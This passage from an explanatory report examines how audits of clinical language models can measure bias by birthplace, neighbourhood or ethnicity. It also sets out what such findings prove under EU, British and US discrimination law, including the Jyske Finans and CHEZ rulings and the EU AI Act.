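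The performance gap measured on these real reports is a gap between areas, not between patients of different origins. The groups don't describe individual patients' lives either, since someone who has never smoked can live in an area with many smokers. The small gap is therefore not evidence that the model works equally well for immigrants or ethnic minorities, though a large one would have been a reason to examine how well it works for poor districts.

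The task also makes a small gap likely, because the answer is already in the report, and a report on a heart valve is unlikely to mention unemployment or smoking in the neighbourhood. If patients from poorer areas had less thorough scans, a model that copied the report correctly would still get a perfect score.

### Where the right answer comes from

Of these audits, only EchoQA measured how well models answer questions about real patients. Guerra-Adames and colleagues note that emergency triage has no accepted standard for which level a patient should have received, so they could show that the imitation treats two versions of a note differently, but not which version it got wrong.

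The Nantes extracts could support a modest audit by birthplace. The hospital knows where nearly all the patients were born, and the annotations supply the correct answers, so it could test any model that had not been trained on the extracts and compare its error rates by birthplace. With error rates near 10%, chance could move the gap between the 1,397 patients born in France and the 239 born abroad by about 4 percentage points either way. The audit could therefore detect a large gap, but the same birthplace gap could occur with very different ethnic gaps, as in the invented hospital.

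Such an audit would also miss the effect of shorter notes. If nobody asked a patient about alcohol, the annotators would have nothing to mark, and a model that reported nothing would be scored as correct. An audit can test whether missing details harm patients only if the right answer comes from outside the note, for example from a later diagnosis.

The table shows how the two invented patients would appear if each of these records covered them.

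| Record | Woman born in Lyon to Algerian-born parents | Man born in Algiers to French parents |
|---|---|---|
| Nantes, birthplace known to the hospital | Born in France | Born abroad |
| Nantes, doctor's note | Perhaps "from Algeria" | Probably no mention |
| Bordeaux, permitted fields | Female, age | Male, age |
| MIMIC, merged race field | White or Other, depending on the entry | White |
| EchoQA, neighbourhood | Same group if they are neighbours | Same group if they are neighbours |

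Only the doctor's note might show that staff could see the woman as North African, and only if the doctor thought her origin worth writing down. An auditor running a prompt experiment can describe her in any way, including in terms that hospitals don't record.

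## What each kind of finding proves in discrimination law

A claimant can win a discrimination case over a gap in a model's error rates only if the gap relates to a ground that the law protects, and birthplace is not always one. In health care, EU law prohibits discrimination by racial or ethnic origin. British law also protects nationality and national origins, and American law protects national origin, which includes country of origin. A gap by birthplace can therefore be central to a case in some countries, while in others it may only suggest discrimination on a protected ground.

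### The EU directive and nationality

The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers health care along with work, education, housing and other services. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of a given ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. If a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the organisation must prove that it did not discriminate.

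The directive does not cover different treatment based on nationality, or treatment that follows from the legal status of people from outside the EU. A hospital could apply different insurance rules to foreign citizens without breaching it, although other EU law protects citizens of member states. Foreign citizens can still complain of ethnic discrimination. For example, a Moroccan woman in Lille would have a claim if a hospital treated her worse because staff saw her as North African.

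The directive can also apply when someone describes people as immigrants rather than by ethnicity. *Race, ethnicity, colour and membership of a national minority*, part of a handbook on European discrimination law, describes *Feryn*, a case in which an employer said publicly that he could not employ "immigrants". The EU's Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination.

The directive sets only a minimum. France's criminal code also prohibits discrimination based on origin, surname or place of residence, so a French patient may have a claim that the directive alone would not support.

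### A car loan in Denmark

Ismar Huskic was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, moved to Denmark in 1993 and became a Danish citizen in 2000. He and his partner, a Danish citizen born in Denmark, applied for a car loan. The lender, Jyske Finans, saw his birthplace on his driving licence and asked him for a copy of his passport or residence permit. Its rules required this of applicants born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. It did not ask his partner for further identification. Denmark's Equal Treatment Board awarded him compensation for indirect discrimination, and a district court upheld the award.

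The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Jyske Finans A/S v Ligebehandlingsnævnet* (2017), found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. It held that ethnic origin depends on several factors, such as common nationality, religion, language and cultural background. Birthplace might be another factor, but it does not by itself justify presuming that someone belongs to a particular ethnic group. A court also cannot presume that each country has only one ethnic group.

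The Court also rejected the argument that the practice favoured ethnic Danes regardless of Huskic's own ethnicity. It reasoned that the rule applied to everyone born outside the area, and indirect discrimination requires a disadvantage for people of a particular ethnic origin. It added that the directive does not cover nationality, which is puzzling because Huskic and his partner were both Danish citizens.

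The two invented patients from Lyon illustrate the Court's point about birthplace. The lender's rule would require extra identification from the man born in Algiers but not from the woman hospital staff perceive as North African.

### Electricity meters in a Roma district

Two years earlier, the Court had treated a different fact about place as possible evidence of ethnic discrimination. In a mostly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, the electricity company CHEZ had put all the meters on pylons at a height of six to seven metres, while elsewhere it installed them at 1.7 metres. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, complained that she could not read her meter to check her bills.

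In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court held that the practice would be direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most of the inhabitants. Nikolova was not Roma herself, but the directive also protects people who suffer alongside the targeted group.

The Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian court but identified evidence that could support a presumption of discrimination:

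- CHEZ used the practice only in districts known to be mainly Roma.
- In other cases, it had claimed that Roma were responsible for most of the meter tampering and illegal connections.
- It had produced no evidence of the tampering, saying that it was common knowledge.
- It had raised every household's meter, whether or not anyone had tampered with it, which suggested that it saw the whole district as potential offenders.

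Even if the company had no ethnic motive, the practice could be indirect discrimination because it affected Roma in much greater proportions than other people. No statistics were available on how many Roma lived in the district. The Bulgarian court relied on the district's reputation as a Roma district and on the undisputed fact that CHEZ used the practice only in such districts. A claimant may therefore be able to establish a link between place and ethnicity even if a hospital has no record of each person's ethnic group.

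### Why place counted in only one case

In *CHEZ*, the company's choice of districts and its statements about Roma connected place with ethnicity. In *Jyske Finans*, the Danish authorities had based their finding only on birthplace, and the rule applied to people born in most of the world's countries. An audit that records only whether patients were born abroad has the same weakness as the claim in *Jyske Finans*.

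The main criticism of *Jyske Finans* concerns indirect discrimination. If a claimant must identify one disadvantaged ethnic group, a practice that harms a single minority can be unlawful, while one that harms every minority is not. Yet a practice of the second kind can affect minorities far more than the majority. In England and Wales in 2011, for example, a rule that burdened everyone born abroad would have affected about 60% of people outside the White British group and 2% of White British people.

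The Court was right that birthplace is a poor guide to an individual's ethnicity, but indirect discrimination depends on a measure's effect on groups. The Court repeated its test from *CHEZ*, which is whether a measure disadvantages far more people with the protected characteristic than without it. But it then rejected the claim without comparing how often the lender's rule affected ethnic Danes and everyone else.

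In a December 2025 case about Danish public housing, the Court largely accepted the criticism. The disputed law requires plans to reduce public family housing in certain deprived areas if more than half the residents are "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". Some tenants had lost or were due to lose their homes. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026), a general criterion can be based on ethnic origin even if it covers several ethnic groups, and a disadvantage can affect more than one, because the directive would otherwise be ineffective.

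The Court kept part of what it said in 2017. Its press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), repeats that neither nationality nor the country of birth of a person or their parents is enough on its own to establish ethnic origin. But courts may also consider the context, including the documents in which lawmakers explained their aims. The Grand Chamber, the larger panel that hears important cases, decided both this case and *CHEZ*, while five judges decided *Jyske Finans*, so this ruling should carry more weight than *Jyske Finans* where the two conflict.

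The Danish category is also closer to ethnicity than birthplace alone, because it depends on parents' birthplace and nationality. Applied to France, it would include the woman from Lyon as a descendant of immigrants and exclude the man from Algiers. An audit that used parents' origins would still not establish ethnicity by itself, but it would provide better evidence than one that used the patient's own birthplace.

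### British and American law

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 counts nationality and national origins as race. Section 9 also allows a racial group to consist of several distinct racial groups, which avoids the main problem in *Jyske Finans*. A claimant could therefore compare patients of British national origin with all others.

Birthplace is still only a proxy for national origins. The man from Algiers does not have Algerian national origins in the usual sense. British courts also distinguish nationality from immigration status. In *Taiwo v Olaigbe* (2016), the Supreme Court held that employers who exploited migrant workers' insecure immigration status had not discriminated against them because of their nationality.

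Claimants can bring an indirect discrimination claim without explaining why a gap exists. The Supreme Court held this in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), where candidates from ethnic minorities were less likely to pass a civil service test and nobody knew why. The employer could still try to justify the test. The ruling helps auditors, who can often measure a language model's errors without being able to explain them.

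In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin, among other grounds, in health programmes that receive federal money. The current regulations define national origin to include a person's or their ancestors' place of origin and the physical, cultural or linguistic characteristics of a national origin group (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024). If they moved to the United States, the definition would cover both patients from Lyon, the man through his birthplace and the woman through her parents'.

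Under section 92.210 of the regulations, hospitals must not discriminate through tools that support clinical decisions. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin or other protected characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. This second duty clearly covers a tool with a box for country of birth. It is less clear whether it covers a language model that reads "from Algeria" in a note, but the general prohibition applies to both tools.

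The rule was still in the federal regulations in mid-July 2026. In October 2025, a court struck down parts of the Section 1557 regulations, but only to the extent that they covered gender identity. The other provisions remain in force, according to the government's notice in the Federal Register (2026).

A later change may matter more for audits. In July 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced that it was ending liability for unintended discriminatory effects under its Title VI regulations. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The change took effect immediately, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).

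The announced change is to the Title VI regulations, not to section 92.210. But Section 1557 relies on Title VI for its protection against discrimination by race, colour and national origin, and for much of its enforcement. HHS therefore seems less likely to act on a gap without evidence of intentional discrimination, although it is unclear how far the change affects Section 1557.

### What the EU AI Act adds

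The EU AI Act of 2024 sets stricter rules for high-risk AI systems, which include those that triage emergency patients. Under Article 10, providers, the companies that develop such a system, must train and test it on data that takes account of the geographical setting where it will be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. They must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them.

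"Geographical" here refers to the place where the system is used, not to patients' origins. A model for a hospital in Lyon should suit the patients and medical practice there, including patients born in Algiers. If a company trained and tested the model on data reflecting that setting, the Act presumes that it has met this requirement. The model could still make more errors about North African patients than about others.

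The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act also allows organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. This permission originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. The amendment moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use AI, so a hospital can now rely on it when auditing a model it has bought. The permission is among the Act's general provisions and should already apply, unlike the postponed duties.

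The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be insufficient for the purpose. The hospital must restrict access to the data it processes, keep them secure, not pass them on, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. It must also record why it needed them.

The invented hospital could show that birthplace was insufficient, because by its own calculations the ethnic gap could be anywhere from −15 to +55 percentage points. It could also explain why tests on invented patients would not be enough. Article 4a provides an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing ethnic data, but a French hospital would still have to collect the data by asking patients, and to respect the constitutional limits on predefined ethnic categories.

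### An audit that finds more errors for patients born abroad

Suppose a hospital audits its model on 10,000 patients with the same mix of birthplaces and ethnic groups as in the earlier example. The model rates 16% of patients born abroad as less urgent than they are, compared with 11% of native-born patients. With this many patients, the margin of error on the five-point gap is less than two points either way. What the finding proves in law depends on where the hospital is.

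| Law | What the gap shows | What further evidence would help |
|---|---|---|
| EU Racial Equality Directive | A disadvantage by birthplace, which is one possible sign of ethnic origin | Evidence that the disadvantage affects one or more ethnic groups |
| UK Equality Act | A probable disadvantage by national origins | Patients' nationality or national origins |
| US Section 1557 | A difference by national origin | Evidence that the hospital treated patients differently because of national origin |

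The reason for the errors matters less under EU law than it does to an engineer. If errors depend only on birthplace, the resulting 2.5-point ethnic gap could still be indirect discrimination, because the Court of Justice does not require an ethnic motive. The Court has set no minimum level of seriousness, but so small a gap may not convince a judge that the practice particularly disadvantages the minority. If errors depend only on ethnicity, the gap is 10 points and the case is much stronger.

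A claimant could strengthen the link to ethnicity by showing that the extra errors mostly affect patients who have Algerian-born parents and speak Arabic. A counterfactual test could support a claim of direct discrimination if the model rated the same patient as less urgent when the note said "North African" instead of "French". If the hospital or the model's developer refused to release the results of such tests, the national court would have to ensure that the refusal did not undermine the claimant's protection under the directive.

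If the court presumed indirect discrimination, the hospital could argue that the model helps it treat urgent cases sooner. That is a legitimate aim, but the hospital would also have to show that using the model in this way was necessary. This would be difficult if most of the extra errors came from interpreted notes and a nurse could check those notes without delaying other patients.
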